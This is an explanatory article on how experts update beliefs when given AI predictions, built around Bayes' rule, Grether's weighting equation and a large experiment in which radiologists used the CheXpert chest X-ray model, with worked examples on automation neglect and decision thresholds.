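# Structural models of how experts update their beliefs on AI predictions

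## Background: combining two opinions with Bayes' rule

Structural models of belief updating are statistical models of how a person revises a probability after receiving new information. Economists have begun to fit them to experts who work with artificial intelligence (AI). Typically, an expert must judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a particular chest abnormality. The expert has their own evidence, such as the X-ray, the patient's history and years of practice. An algorithm then gives a probability for the same question, and the expert reports a final probability and decides what to do. Economists use the models to measure how much weight the expert gave each source and to compare those weights with what the laws of probability prescribe.

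Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 227 professional radiologists the predictions of an algorithm that outperformed most of them, but the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average. To work out what they could have gained, we need to know how an ideal reasoner would combine the AI's prediction with what the radiologists already know. The expert's *own signal* is everything the expert knows about a case apart from the AI's prediction, and the *AI signal* is the probability that the AI reports.

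### Odds, likelihood ratios and the update term

The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about −1.39, 0 and 1.39 in those three cases.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simple when written in odds. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the condition is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the condition is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

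Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, illustrates the rule with an example by the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and a second holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red urn? Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra red chips raise the odds from 1:1 to about 30:1, a probability of 97%. Most people's intuitive answer is 70% or 80%.

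For an expert with an AI, the own signal supplies the starting odds and the AI signal supplies the new evidence:

log-odds given both signals = own log-odds + update term

The update term is the logarithm of the AI signal's likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the AI outputs this number when the condition is present, divided by the probability that it does so when the condition is absent. Both probabilities have to come from cases that look the same to the expert. The probability implied by the sum is the *Bayesian benchmark*, and a person who always arrives at it counts here as a Bayesian with correct beliefs.

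The calculation is easier if the two signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true state is known, neither signal gives any further information about the other. Two competent readers can satisfy this assumption and still agree often, because both track the truth, but their signals must be uncorrelated among patients who all have the condition and among patients who all lack it. A radiologist and an algorithm looking at the same image will often violate the assumption, and the section on correlation neglect covers the consequences.

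Suppose the signals are independent, 200 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and the AI reports 60% for 50 patients, 30 of whom have it. The AI gives that report for 15% of the patients with the condition (30 of 200) and 2.5% of those without it (20 of 800). The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and the update term is 1.79. A radiologist who would have said 40% unaided starts from odds of 2/3, or log-odds of −0.41. Adding the update term gives log-odds of 1.39, which is equivalent to odds of 4 and a probability of 80%.

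That answer is higher than either opinion, which surprises people who expect the average, 50%. But only 20% of patients have the condition, so 40% and 60% are both evidence for it, and two independent pieces of evidence are stronger together than either is alone. An AI report of 20% would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the radiologist at 40%, whereas averaging would lower the estimate to 30%. Averaging can err in either direction because it ignores how common the condition is.

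### From a belief to an action

A radiologist must also decide whether to recommend follow-up. If the probability of the condition is *p*, following up risks a false positive, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false positive. Dismissing the case risks a false negative, with an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a false negative. Follow-up has the lower expected loss when the odds of the condition exceed the *decision threshold*, which is the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative.

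If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is odds of 1, or a probability of 50%. The radiologist in the example would dismiss the case at 40% without the AI and follow it up at 80% with it. If a missed condition does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to odds of 0.25, or 20%. The radiologist would then follow up either way, so the AI's report would change the radiologist's belief but not what happens to the patient. Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs, one between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test. A test is worth doing only when the probability lies between these cut-offs, because only then could the result change the treatment.

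### Why free information cannot hurt a Bayesian

Suppose a radiologist correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of having a condition, and a missed case is as bad as a false alarm. Without an AI, the radiologist dismisses all 100 patients and misses 40 cases. A crude AI then flags 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it, independently of what the radiologist saw. It flags 32 patients who have the condition and 12 who do not. The radiologist now follows up on the flagged patients, who each have a 73% chance of having the condition, and dismisses the rest, who each have a 14% chance. This reduces the errors from 40 to 20, with 12 false alarms and 8 missed cases.

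The 12 healthy patients are worse off than before, so the AI does mislead the radiologist in individual cases, but it cannot make the radiologist's decisions worse on average. A much weaker AI might flag half of the patients with the condition and 40% of the others. A flagged patient would then have a 45% chance of having the condition, which is still below the threshold. The radiologist would continue to dismiss everyone, so the AI would neither help nor harm.

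Skyrms gives a short general proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who decides before the information arrives must pick one action for every possible result, while someone who waits can pick the best action for each. They can still pick the same action every time, so the expected payoff from waiting is at least as high, and it is strictly higher if some result that might occur would change the choice. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967. Skyrms traces the idea back through L. J. Savage's 1954 book to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected forerunner from 1931.

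The proof assumes that the information is free and that getting it does not change the facts. Skyrms's counterexample to the second condition is a man who checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The proof also assumes that the person expects to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such people decide.

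For AI advice, a more important condition than these is that the expert's probabilities match the real frequencies, including those that describe how reliable the AI is. Good's theorem concerns what a person *expects* to gain, but patients actually gain only if this condition holds. A radiologist who greatly overestimates the AI could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still do harm. Average harm from free advice is therefore evidence of an updating error in a broad sense, meaning that the expert either does not follow Bayes' rule or follows it with wrong beliefs about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave open which of the two applies to their radiologists.

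The guarantee also holds group by group. Among cases with the same expert signal and the same AI signal, a Bayesian with correct beliefs takes the best available action, so adding the AI cannot worsen that group's average outcome. Researchers can therefore look for harm in parts of the data even when the overall effect is zero. Agarwal and colleagues found such harm for a range of signals and rejected the hypothesis that their radiologists were Bayesians with correct beliefs.

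The theorem applies to losses that weight each type of error as the expert does, and a plain count of errors can rise even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and take 100 patients, each with a 10% probability of disease. Without the AI, the radiologist dismisses them all and misses 10 cases, for a loss of 40. With the crude AI from before, a flagged patient's probability is 31%, above the 20% threshold, so the radiologist follows up the flagged patients and ends with 18 false alarms and 2 misses. The errors have doubled from 10 to 20, but the loss has fallen to 26. More wrong decisions alone would therefore be weak evidence against Bayesian updating. Comparing reported probabilities with the Bayesian benchmark avoids the problem, since the benchmark does not depend on how anyone weights the errors.

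### What "structural" means

The simplest way to study AI advice is to show it in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in others. The difference in mean outcomes is the average treatment effect. It is a good measure of whether this AI, shown in this way, helped these experts. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants to show the advice only when the AI is confident, or to train radiologists to trust it more.

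A structural study starts from a decision rule that could have produced the data and estimates the rule's parameters. *Structural Behavioral Economics* (DellaVigna, 2018) gives a similar definition, in which the study produces confidence intervals for the key behavioural parameters. Researchers can then use the parameters to compute how people would behave under an untried policy.

Estimating parameters can also reveal errors that the direction of an effect does not. In DellaVigna's example, an American employer changed its retirement savings plan so that workers had to opt out instead of opting in, and participation rose from about 45% to about 90%. Standard economic theory predicts a rise but fails to explain its size. DellaVigna calculates that even a worker one year from retirement would need to find the paperwork as unpleasant as losing $1,000 to justify staying out. Similarly, radiologists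 move toward the AI's number when they see it, as many Bayesians would in their place, so only the size of the move can distinguish good updating from bad.

Structural models require more assumptions. DellaVigna warns that the confidence interval around a policy prediction does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong, and recommends testing models on data not used to estimate them.

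### From urns to X-rays

The decision rule in the radiology study comes from the economist David Grether. It takes the Bayesian sum and puts a weight on each part:

reported log-odds = *b* × update term + *d* × own log-odds

A Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1, and the section on automation neglect explains what other values mean.

The experiments behind this equation began in the 1960s, when the psychologist Edwards and his student Larry Phillips drew poker chips in front of participants and compared their answers with Bayes' rule. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then shifted the field toward hypothetical stories and the mental shortcuts people use to judge them. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, returned to physical draws to test one of the psychologists' claims, that people ignore how common something was to begin with. Participants saw six draws and guessed which of two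 populations the draws came from. The prior probability of the first population was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and some participants earned a bonus for accuracy. Grether regressed the guesses on the log-likelihood ratio and the log prior odds, estimating a separate weight for each. The results confirmed the claim for participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. Grether (1992), in *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic*, again made every draw in plain view, this time from bingo cages, and got three times as many nonsensical answers when participants weren't paid for accuracy.

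Benjamin's review, which became a handbook chapter in 2019, pools 16 papers in this tradition. Where the two states started out equally likely, the average weight on new evidence was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. The weight on prior odds was 0.60. On average, people moved far too little. Benjamin doesn't treat these weights as fixed traits, because the weight on new evidence shrinks as samples grow and as each draw becomes more informative. Benjamin uses the equation to describe departures from Bayes' rule, not to explain them. This is a problem for a structural reading because if *b* depends on how strong the evidence is, an estimate made with one AI may not carry over to a better one.

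In urn experiments, the experimenter chooses the mix of chips, so anyone who knows, for example, that 70% are red can easily calculate the likelihood ratio. Nobody can do this with X-rays, because researchers cannot see what a radiologist noticed in an image, radiologists differ in skill, and the update term depends on how far the AI's reading overlaps with the radiologist's. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most earlier applications of Grether's equation either isolated one of its two parts by design or gave participants signals from a known joint distribution.

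Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process) that when people do not know how a piece of advice was produced, there is no unique Bayesian answer to judge them against unless one assumes something about how they think it was produced. A researcher who can measure the AI's true reliability can work out what a well-informed Bayesian would have concluded. If a participant concluded something else, though, the researcher cannot tell from this whether the participant reasoned badly or was just badly informed.

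Researchers still have reason to study experts outside the laboratory, because people may behave differently at work. Benjamin cites an experiment in which accounting students made better use of evidence when the problem was about accounting, and another in which traders neglected base rates more when the assets were called stocks instead of balls and urns. A hospital could not infer from either result in which direction its own radiologists err. Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what a radiologist had seen in a case, so they had some radiologists judge the same case with and without the AI, and used the unaided report as a proxy.

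## The radiology experiment and the effect of AI assistance

Agarwal and colleagues took their cases from the records of 324 patients at Stanford University's hospitals. Every patient had a chest X-ray and a clinical history, made up of the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some histories were far more useful than others. One doctor wrote only "Trauma", while another described the patient's symptoms and named three possible diagnoses.

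The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. This gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the history, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, and all three together. The history matters because the AI does not use it. For example, a white patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and the image alone cannot establish which. If the patient has no cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely.

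The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers released in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It is an academic system and is now dated. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a newer system that was fine-tuned on 384,208 chest X-rays and then evaluated in a prospective hospital study. Radiologists might respond differently to a better system's predictions.

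### What the radiologists reported

Radiologists normally write their findings as free text, which cannot be used to fit Grether's equation. In this experiment, they instead set a slider to the probability that each abnormality was present. The slider had six labelled bands, from "highly unlikely" below 10% to "highly likely" at 90% and above. Unless they had ruled the abnormality out, they also recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The treating doctor usually makes this decision, so the researchers asked the radiologists to answer as if they were that doctor (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025, *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*).

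The interface covered 104 possible findings, but the main results concern two broad ones that CheXpert predicts. *Airspace opacity* means that part of the lung looks white because something other than air fills it. *Cardiomediastinal abnormality* means that the heart or the central part of the chest looks abnormal.

The researchers scored the answers against a *diagnostic standard* of 0 or 1, which they obtained by averaging the judgements of five specialist radiologists and applying a threshold. The *deviation* is the absolute difference between a reported probability and this standard. A report of 30% has a deviation of 0.3 if the specialists judged the condition absent and 0.7 if they judged it present.

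The researchers settled on the two broad findings partway through the experiment. In January, Agarwal (2022) registered a plan for a first group of radiologists, titled *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, with two primary sets of outcomes: all findings, and all findings with AI predictions. A June plan for the remaining radiologists, registered under the same title, added the broad findings with AI predictions as a third set. The change makes little difference to the average effect of AI, which is also close to zero on the wider set.

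### Three designs

Estimating how radiologists update their beliefs requires two reports from the same radiologist on the same case, one with the AI and one without it. Collecting both is difficult because a radiologist who has already seen a case may remember it. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs with different weaknesses.

In design 1, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. No radiologist saw the same patient twice, so memory cannot distort the results, and the design is well suited to measuring average effects. But it cannot identify updating. If a radiologist reports 30% for one patient without AI and 60% for another patient with it, we don't know what the radiologist would have reported for the second patient without AI.

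In design 2, 33 radiologists each read 60 patients in all four conditions, spread over four sessions. They sometimes saw the AI's prediction for a patient before giving their "unaided" report on the same patient, and could have remembered it. The researchers therefore left a washout period of at least two weeks between sessions. This seems to have worked, since radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when they saw it in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one.

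Design 3 had 35 radiologists read 50 patient cases without AI and then the same 50 with it. The unaided reports always came first, so the AI could not have influenced them. But a radiologist might change an answer because of the second look, and this design cannot separate that from the effect of the AI. The researchers tested for order effects in the other designs and found none on diagnostic quality, although radiologists got faster with practice.

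All three designs contribute to the average effects below, but the estimates of updating in later sections use only designs 2 and 3, which included 68 of the 227 radiologists. Nearly half of those 68 were in design 2, where all the participants worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system, and took part without pay. Their probability reports were about as accurate as everyone else's, but they recommended follow-up more often (40% of the time, compared with 27% in design 1 and 23% in design 3), and their recommendations matched the diagnostic standard less often.

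Having each radiologist work in several conditions also saves money. Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so comparing separate groups with and without AI would take a very large sample, which would be expensive because radiologists cost roughly $10 per patient. When the researchers kept only the first condition each radiologist worked in for designs 1 and 2, the standard error on the effect of AI rose from 0.004 to 0.018, which is too large to detect any plausible effect.

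### Training and incentives

The researchers told participants how CheXpert was developed and how accurate it was for various conditions, and showed them 50 randomly chosen X-rays with its predictions. Participants also learned that the AI uses only the image, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice, so general distrust probably doesn't explain the results that follow.

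However, the training covered how often the AI is right but not how its errors overlap with a radiologist's own. The correct update term depends on both, so even an attentive participant would have had to guess the overlap.

In designs 1 and 3, a random subset of participants could win $120 for accurate reports, under a rule that made honest probabilities the most likely to win. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without AI. Participants seem to have tried about as hard as they would at work. The radiologists who first read these X-rays at Stanford disagreed with the diagnostic standard in 19% of cases, the same rate as the participants when they had the clinical history but no AI.

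### How accurate the AI was

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided report reached 0.88, higher than 86% of them. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a person who combined the two well would have done better than either alone.

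CheXpert outperformed most of the radiologists on some conditions but not on others. It ranked at the 89th percentile for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), but at the 42nd for fluid in the lungs (edema) and the 43rd for air around the lung (pneumothorax).

The AUC also depends only on how a reader ranks patients, so an AI could double all its probabilities and keep the same score. This matters here because CheXpert's predictions averaged about 31% in design 1, roughly twice the share of cases that the specialists judged positive. Someone who took a prediction of 40% at face value would probably have overestimated the risk.

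### The average effect

Without AI, radiologists' reports differed from the AI's prediction by 0.212 on average. When they saw the prediction, this gap shrank by about 18%, but their average deviation from the diagnostic standard barely changed, rising by 0.003 from a baseline of 0.226 (standard error 0.004). The 95% confidence interval, about −0.005 to +0.011, rules out an improvement of more than about 2%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

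Clinical history reduced the deviation by 0.009, or 4%, a small but statistically significant gain. It did not detectably change the effect of the AI.

AI assistance does slightly better on a different measure, the accuracy of yes-or-no diagnoses. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings with AI predictions, counting any reported probability above 50% as a positive diagnosis. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Accuracy is high even without AI because most of these findings are rare, and the gain amounts to avoiding about one error in twenty.

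The average effect also hides differences between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of radiologists improved with the AI, but it is hard to predict which ones. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the participants and found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, familiarity with AI tools and unaided performance did not predict who gained. Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more, as did better-calibrated ones, whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, but only when the analysis included both traits. With accuracy alone, the association fell just short of statistical significance, and with calibration alone it disappeared. Martin did not preregister this analysis, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test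 than as a basis for choosing who gets the AI.

### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

Radiologists moved toward a more accurate adviser but did not become more accurate overall. Agarwal and colleagues explain that gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, seeing its prediction brought radiologists closer to the diagnostic standard. Seeing predictions between 20% and 60% made their reports worse and their decisions less accurate. Predictions between 60% and 80% seemed to help, but the sample was too small to be sure, and there were too few cases above 80% to say much.

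The harm from uncertain predictions is the main evidence that the radiologists were not Bayesians with correct beliefs (the section on what the errors cost discusses whether absolute deviation is a sound measure of this harm). CheXpert's high average prediction could be one cause of the harm. A radiologist who is fairly sure that a patient is healthy might see a prediction of 40% and raise their estimate, although patients with that prediction may have the condition much less than 40% of the time. The radiologist would then have a mistaken belief about the AI, but could still be reasoning by Bayes' rule.

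The researchers also used designs 2 and 3 to group cases by what the radiologist had reported without AI. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent. This evidence is weaker, because chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a radiologist's reports on a healthy patient vary around 15%. If the unaided report happens to be 5%, the next one will probably be higher, and the AI will seem to have done harm. The AI will seem to have helped if the unaided report is 40%, because the next one will probably be lower.

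Yu and colleagues showed the problem in these data. A radiologist's unaided error and gain from AI were strongly related when measured on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they were measured on separate cases. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction for a patient is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

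A third way to divide the cases is by how wrong the AI was. Yu and colleagues found that predictions within 20 percentage points of the specialists' average improved radiologists' reports by 0.7 points, while predictions more than 80 points off worsened them by 17 points. Even a perfect Bayesian would do worse when a usually reliable adviser makes a large mistake, so this does not show that radiologists updated badly. The direction of the error is more informative. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too low still improved reports by 2.7 points, while predictions that were too high by the same amount worsened them by 2.9 points.

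A likely reason is that the radiologists' own reported probabilities were too high. They averaged 23% on the two main findings, while the specialists judged only 15% of cases positive, so even AI predictions that were too low could move the radiologists in the right direction. But this cannot fully explain the gains and losses. When Agarwal and colleagues rescaled the radiologists' reports to match the observed frequencies, the AI still helped when it predicted absence with confidence and hurt when its predictions were uncertain.

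### How far the results depend on the diagnostic standard

The researchers had good reason to rely on a panel, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for instance, can be confirmed only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. Where tests do exist, doctors order them mainly for patients whose X-rays looked suspicious. Medical records therefore reveal little about the patients whom a radiologist dismissed, while a panel can judge every patient.

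The five specialists work at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and each have at least ten years of experience. Each read all 324 cases with the clinical history. The researchers averaged their probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. Unlike a majority vote, averaging takes into account how sure each specialist was. The US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar panels to evaluate medical AI. Agarwal and colleagues argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to a consensus of experienced specialists, even if that consensus is sometimes wrong.

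The panel of five could be wrong, so the researchers tested several alternatives to it. Two of them use the average unaided judgement of all participants except the radiologist whose report is being scored. The table gives the AI's percentile among the radiologists and the change in deviation when radiologists saw only the AI's prediction or only the clinical history, with standard errors in brackets. Negative changes are improvements.

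| Diagnostic standard | AI's percentile | Effect of AI | Effect of history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists, cut at 50% (main version) | 78 | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| Specialists, cut at 30% | 78 | −0.001 (0.004) | −0.011 (0.004) |
| Specialists, ambiguous cases dropped | 61 | +0.007 (0.004) | −0.004 (0.004) |
| Specialists, average probability with no cut | – | −0.006 (0.003) | −0.007 (0.003) |
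| Other participants, with history | 43 | +0.008 (0.004) | −0.014 (0.004) |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48 | +0.019 (0.004) | +0.003 (0.004) |

The AI's ranking is the least robust result. It falls from the 78th percentile to the 43rd when the standard comes from other participants who had the clinical history. That comparison may be unfair to the AI, since participants probably share habits that would make their reports agree with each other. But the AI also drops to the 61st percentile when the researchers keep the specialists' standard and remove only the ambiguous cases. It would be safer to say that CheXpert was about as good as a typical participant, and perhaps considerably better, than to say that it beat three-quarters of them.

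Agarwal and colleagues defend their standard partly by noting that the alternative yes-or-no versions agree with it in at least 88.9% of cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because the specialists judged only about 15% of cases positive, so labeling every case negative would match their standard about 85% of the time. The other participants judged 11% positive when they had the patient's history. If these figures all cover the same cases, the participants' average assessment was positive in only about half of the cases the specialists judged positive.

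The benefit of clinical history is also less certain than the main result suggests. It is largest when the standard comes from participants who had read the history, and it disappears when it comes from participants who had not. The specialists had also read the history, so some of the 4% gain may reflect radiologists agreeing with people who had seen the same notes rather than diagnosing better.

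The same reasoning applies to the worst result for the AI, +0.019, which uses a standard set by radiologists who had seen neither the AI's predictions nor the patient's history. A radiologist who moves toward the AI will tend to move away from that standard, whether or not the AI is right. The best result, −0.006, is an improvement of about 3%. No version shows a large average benefit from the AI.

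The researchers' better defence is that they repeated the analysis by AI prediction under each of these standards and report qualitatively the same results. Radiologists gained from AI assistance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and lost when it was uncertain. The researchers' argument that radiologists do not update as correct Bayesians depends on those losses, and does not require the AI to be better than most radiologists.

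## Automation neglect: giving the AI too little weight

One possible reason why the radiologists gained so little is that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues use Grether's equation to measure this:

posterior log-odds = *b* × update term + *d* × own log-odds

A radiologist's own log-odds come from their report without the AI, and their posterior log-odds come from their report with it. Radiologists might also get the update term wrong by forgetting that the AI uses the same X-ray as they do. This section sets that error aside and assumes that they can err only in the two weights.

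### Relative and absolute underweighting

*Automation neglect* means giving the AI signal less weight than one's own (*b* below *d*), and *automation bias* means giving it more (*b* above *d*). Automation neglect is different from under-reacting to the AI in absolute terms, which means *b* is below 1.

The radiologist from the background section says 40% unaided and should reach 80% after an update term of 1.79. If *b* and *d* are both 0.5, the radiologist reaches only 67%. This is a clear under-reaction, but it counts as neither automation neglect nor automation bias because the radiologist discounts both sources equally. With *b* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, the radiologist would count as having automation bias while still giving the AI less weight than it deserves.

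Agarwal and colleagues' main estimates for radiologists are 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. The gap nearly disappears when they first correct the unaided reports for miscalibration, which gives weights of 0.60 and 0.64. The corrected weights fit radiologists who underuse all their evidence much better than radiologists who underuse only the AI.

Many people use the two terms more loosely. Pranav Rajpurkar, who coauthored the study, told the trade magazine Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI (automation bias) and sometimes discount valid findings (automation neglect). One radiologist can show both on the same day in that usage, but only one of them in the equation, where each radiologist has a single pair of weights for all cases.

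### Why too little weight does no harm

Suppose that *d* = 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1, so the radiologist gives their own signal full weight and discounts only the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the AI then never makes the radiologist's decision worse, whatever the two signals and the decision threshold are.

Write *y* for the own log-odds, *x* for the update term and *t* for the logarithm of the decision threshold. There are three rules to compare:

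- Without the AI, the radiologist follows up if *y* > *t*.
- With the AI, the radiologist follows up if *y* + *bx* > *t*.
- A Bayesian with the AI follows up if *y* + *x* > *t*.

Suppose the AI changes the radiologist's decision from dismissing the case to following it up. Then *y* is at or below *t* but *y* + *bx* is above it, so *bx*, and therefore *x*, is positive. Since *b* is at most 1, *x* is at least as large as *bx*, so *y* + *x* is also above *t* and the Bayesian would follow up too. If the AI changes the decision from following up to dismissing, *x* must be negative, and the same argument shows that the Bayesian would also dismiss. If the AI doesn't change the decision, the radiologist is as well off as before.

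The radiologist updates in the same direction as the Bayesian but by less, so if the radiologist's update crosses the threshold, the Bayesian's does too. As before, the guarantee applies to average outcomes, not individual patients. The proof still holds if *b* varies between cases, as long as it stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose a missed condition is twice as bad as a false alarm, which sets the decision threshold at odds of 0.5. This is close to what Agarwal and colleagues estimate for the median radiologist in their experiment. The radiologist should follow up when the probability of the condition exceeds one third (log-odds of −0.69). Unaided, the radiologist puts the probability at 20% (log-odds of −1.39) and would dismiss the case. The AI signal has an update term of +2.

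The Bayesian's log-odds rise to 0.61, a probability of 65%, so the Bayesian follows up. A radiologist with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 1 adds only 0.52, which brings the log-odds to −0.87, a probability of 30%, and still dismisses the case. Among 100 such patients, about 65 have the condition. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 2, dismissing all 100 gives a total loss of 130, and following them all up gives a total loss of 35. The radiologist forgoes a large gain, but would have dismissed the same 100 patients without the AI.

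With a weight this low, the AI rarely changes a decision. To move from 20% to the threshold, the Bayesian needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The radiologist multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by 0.26, and so needs a ratio of about 14 (2 raised to the power 1/0.26).

### Why too much weight can do harm

The proof fails when *b* is above 1, because the radiologist can cross a threshold that the Bayesian does not reach. With the same threshold and the same unaided 20%, but *b* = 2 and an update term of +0.5, the Bayesian moves to 29% and dismisses the case, while the radiologist moves to 40% and follows it up. Among 100 such patients, following up instead of dismissing raises the expected loss from about 58 to 71, so the radiologist would have done better without the AI.

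The AI causes mistakes only when its signal is moderately strong, which for this radiologist means an update term between 0.35 and 0.69. A weaker signal would not change the decision, and a stronger one would persuade the Bayesian as well. A radiologist with automation bias could therefore still gain from the AI on average, if it often gives strong signals and seldom gives moderate ones.

### The guarantee depends on the other weight too

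Radiologists with automation neglect are safe from harm only if *d*, the weight on their own log-odds, is also 1. Those log-odds come from the unaided report, so a *d* below 1 means that radiologists give their own opinion less weight when they see an AI prediction, even if the prediction contains no information.

Suppose a radiologist's own log-odds are −0.75, a probability of 32%. That is just below the threshold of −0.69, so the radiologist dismisses the case. If the radiologist then sees an AI signal with an update term of zero and *d* = 0.88, the log-odds become 0.88 × −0.75 = −0.66, or 34%. The radiologist now follows up, despite having learned nothing from the signal. If *b* = 0.26, the radiologist follows up even when the AI signal is slight evidence against the condition, with an update term of −0.1.

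Agarwal and colleagues' proposition also covers this case. Whenever *d* differs from 1 and the threshold is not even odds, the AI makes the decision worse for some combination of signals. Even odds are an exception because they correspond to log-odds of zero, and shrinking a number toward zero never changes its sign. At that threshold, only the ratio of the two weights affects the decision, so the AI never worsens the decisions of a radiologist with automation neglect, whatever *d* is.

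In practice, a *d* of 0.88 probably does little damage by itself. With an uninformative AI signal and a threshold of one third, it changes the decision only for radiologists whose initial estimate is between about 31% and 33%. A mistake in these close calls does little harm. In the example, following up 100 such patients instead of dismissing them raises the expected loss from about 64 to 68. But the estimated *d* in Agarwal and colleagues' preferred model is clearly different from 1, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to their radiologists, even setting aside correlation neglect.

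### What a low weight on the AI can mean

A low *b* means that radiologists changed their estimates less than the AI's actual reliability justified. We can't tell from the reported probabilities alone which of several possible reasons is right.

The radiologists may have misjudged the AI's accuracy. In the background section's example, the AI reports 60% for 15% of patients with the condition and 2.5% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose a radiologist believes that the figure for patients without the condition is 9.4%. The radiologist would then think the likelihood ratio is only 1.6, and even if they applied Bayes' rule correctly, they would be indistinguishable from someone with *b* = 0.26. Few participants said the AI was inaccurate, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because someone can consider an AI accurate and still misjudge its likelihood ratio by this much.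 Distrust would have the same effect, for example if a radiologist accepted the AI's published accuracy but doubted that it applied to the patient at hand.

Overconfidence is another possible explanation. It lowers *b* if it makes radiologists think that the AI has little to add to what they have already seen. Overconfidence does not always have this effect. Radiologists who overrate their own reading might report 5% when 10% would be right, but this exaggeration is already in their unaided report. If they then add the full update term, both weights are still 1. Martin's finding that better-calibrated radiologists gained more is consistent with overconfidence lowering *b*, and a fact-checking experiment in a later section tests this explanation more directly.

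The low weight may also have nothing to do with AI. In the urn experiments that Benjamin pooled, participants gave new evidence less weight than the prior odds. Their behavior fits the definition of automation neglect above, although the evidence came from poker chips rather than an AI.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer an explanation for this kind of under-reaction in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They argue that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. People therefore treat evidence as closer to medium strength than it is, which makes them overreact to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence.

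To test this, Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 participants a single card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. They varied the strength of the evidence by changing the mix of suits. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The weight they gave the evidence fell below 1 once a card's suit matched the right deck more than about 64% of the time, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The researchers found the same pattern when basketball fans judged a team's chances of winning, and in the prices of sports bets and stock options.

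If radiologists behave this way, they would give a better AI less weight, even if they trusted it just as much. The guarantee against harm would also fail for weak signals, where *b* rises above 1.

However, this effect is too small to explain the radiology estimate by itself. In Augenblick and colleagues' fitted formula, the weight is 0.88 × *S*^(−0.24), where *S* is the size of the correct update in log-odds. The weight for an update of 2 is about 0.75, which would move the radiologist in the worked example from 20% to 53%, well past the threshold. The weight would fall to 0.26 only if the update were about 160, far larger than any medical test could provide.

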